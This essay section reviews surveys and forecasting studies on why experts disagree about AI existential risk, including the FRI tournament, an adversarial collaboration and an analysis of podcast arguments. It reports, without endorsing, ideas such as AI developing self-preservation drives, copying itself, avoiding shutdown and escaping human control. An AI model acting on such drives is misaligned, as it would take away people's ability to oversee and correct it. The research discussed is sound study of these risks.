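Large surveys have mostly recorded how worried people are. In an AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all causes combined. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

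The experts and superforecasters barely converged, although the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments. Both groups gave AI the highest extinction risk of any cause, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Alexander's own estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was 33%, far above both medians. The groups differed in profession, background and many other ways, so the eightfold gap between their AI medians doesn't show that they conceived of superintelligence differently.

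In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for reasons behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and the 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry, but at most about ten safety researchers took part.

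The difference between Field's clusters resembles the difference between Drexler's services and a single mind with its own aims, but it concerns goals and control. None of the nine statements was about whether intelligence is general, how far machines could surpass people, or whether the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a good guide. Field says the second group thinks of future AIs as more like species than tools, but this is his interpretation, since no statement mentioned species.

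He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. In his sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

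### Sceptics and worried forecasters

FRI followed its tournament with a small study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) describe in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts.

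The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking to one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, they could summarise each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their minds. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

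The researchers also asked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change people's estimates, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many specific abilities mattered even less.

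The groups hardly disagreed about whether AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the worried group gave 88%.

The two groups' answers diverged on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

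This is the best evidence here that premise 5 describes real forecasters. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to reach the kind of dominance humans have over animals. A belief that AI will never be very clever therefore can't explain their low risk estimates.

But the question was about power rather than intelligence. A sceptic might accept that a machine's intelligence could exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds that of chimpanzees, and still think that factories, armies and human resistance would keep it from taking over. Some sceptics said that physical abilities would matter too, or that many uncommon tasks would still need people. Rosenberg and Morris's team were unsure why the sceptics expected such a long delay. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the question hard to interpret.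 In a comment on the study, he asked whether it would count if people followed the advice of AIs that truly served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AIs.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's estimate was about 167 times the sceptics' estimate. If the groups differed only on the middle term in the simple three-step calculation, and the worried group put it at 0.9, the sceptics would have to put it at about 0.005. More plausibly, the groups disagreed about several steps.

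The definition of catastrophe also affected the estimates. For the 2100 forecasts, catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Billions of people living permanently under machine control would not have counted, though Carlsmith would call that an existential catastrophe.

When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme harms, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the median forecast was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Because both the period and the outcomes changed, we can't tell which change brought the forecasts closer together.

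The worried participants often started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached new continents. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Such a sceptic could find each premise of the species-level argument plausible and still not trust the conclusion.

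### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger set of arguments. In their September 2026 revision, they used AI models to extract 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, along with the guests' reasons, from Lex Fridman podcast interviews between April 2018 and March 2026. The models then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as having incompatible conclusions.

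For nearly all these pairs, the models identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. They also recorded how common each type of premise was in the arguments. Koçak and colleagues don't give the shares for definitions in their main results, so the last row shows what remains after subtracting the other shares.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
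|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What words mean | About 5.5% | About 4.1% |

Definitions account for very few of the disagreements. LeCun, for example, denies that general intelligence exists, but he and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed mainly about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually, whether many good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies is a useful guide when a failure would be final.

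This doesn't refute premise 5, which is about what people picture, not only how they define a word. If one guest said that a much more intelligent machine would escape human control and another said it wouldn't, the models would probably record a disagreement about causes, even if the guests disagreed because one was thinking of Einstein and the other of humans among chimpanzees. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, and the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument.

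The most common mechanisms on each side still suggest what matters to the guests. Twelve pessimists described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals left no room for people. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Another optimistic argument was that AI lacks drives that would lead it to harm people because it is designed rather than evolved. Only some of these differences are about how capable AI could become.

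The guests are not a representative sample of experts, because someone chose to invite them and they chose what to talk about. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers, but language models made the comparisons.

### Belief in general intelligence and expected gains

People who give general intelligence a large role also seem to expect AI to gain more from each round of improving itself. This is an informal impression, not a survey result, but there is a good reason to expect the two views to go together. Suppose an AI has ten skills, and a month's work makes one of them 10% better. If the skills are separate, the other nine stay the same, but if all ten depend on one shared ability, the same work could improve them all, including the AI's skill at improving AI.

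A person can hold either of the two beliefs without the other. A collection of narrow programs could improve quickly because engineers can copy them and run them on faster computers, while a very general AI could improve slowly if it had to wait for experiments or new hardware.

The two beliefs could also occur together because people pick up both from a community they join, without reasoning from one to the other. Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are far more worried than most people, and that this may distort his judgment. In the 2024 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

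An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people different ideas about AI. In a similar study by Field, each participant read one of four texts: an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a 2000 essay by Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the differences between the texts' effects were too small to rule out chance.

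Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also compared arguments and styles, not conceptions of intelligence. All participants used the same definition of AGI, an AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field notes that in earlier surveys, forecasts depended on which definition of AGI the researchers used. The wording of a definition can therefore change what people predict, but that finding doesn't show that it changes how dangerous they think AI is.

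Researchers could test premise 5 directly by asking half of a group to think of intelligence as what separates Einstein from other people, and the other half to think of it as what separates people from chimpanzees. Everyone would then estimate how capable AI will become, how much power it will have, and how likely a catastrophe is. If the two halves differed only on the likelihood of catastrophe, the chimpanzee comparison might have frightened people without changing what they thought AI could do.

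### Charges of bias in both directions

Yudkowsky argues that the wrong idea of intelligence makes people underestimate AI. Past forecasts give some support to the view that people underestimate its progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters in the tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI outcomes that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

These figures make the forecasts look worse than they were, because they cover only events that happened. If a forecaster correctly gives many events a 25% chance, a quarter of them will happen, despite her having given each only 25%. The comparison still suggests that the experts did better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers by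 mid-2025. That is fewer than a quarter of the tournament's 172 questions, a total given in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

People who underestimate AI's progress don't necessarily underestimate its risk by much. The sceptics in the 2024 study already put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at 90%. Raising this to 100% would increase their risk estimate by only about a ninth if nothing else changed. Faster progress would raise it more if it convinced them that machines could dominate people long before 2450.

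Steven Pinker and Magnus Vinding argue, conversely, that the concept of intelligence leads people to overestimate the danger. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean both doing well on tests and having power over the world may treat every better test score as a step towards rule by machines. Pinker has also quoted the technologist Ramez Naam on the physical steps that would slow an AI's attempts to build better hardware, however fast it could think.

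This charge applies to the worried participants who reasoned from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. It applies less well to Carlsmith, who distinguishes intelligence from power, accepts the objection about mice, and still puts the risk above 10%. His example shows that people can be worried without the confusion, though not that other worried people avoid it.

Either charge could be true of some people, and the surveys don't show which mistake is more common. To test the charges, researchers would have to measure what people mean by intelligence separately from how much risk they see. They would also need a way to tell which estimates were too low or too high, and nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet.

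Accusations about motives have a similar problem. The forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* says that motivated reasoning may partly explain the gap between experts and superforecasters, but that this explanation isn't convincing without further evidence because the accusation is so easy to reverse. Experts might exaggerate a danger that makes their field seem important, or play it down so that people admire the technology they work on. Similarly, an estimate alone doesn't show whether a sceptic has confused intelligence with IQ or a worried person has confused it with power.

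Most of the short-term questions in the 2024 study will have answers in 2030, which will show whether the sceptics or the worried group better understood how AI was developing. Rosenberg and Morris's team leave open how much to trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100.
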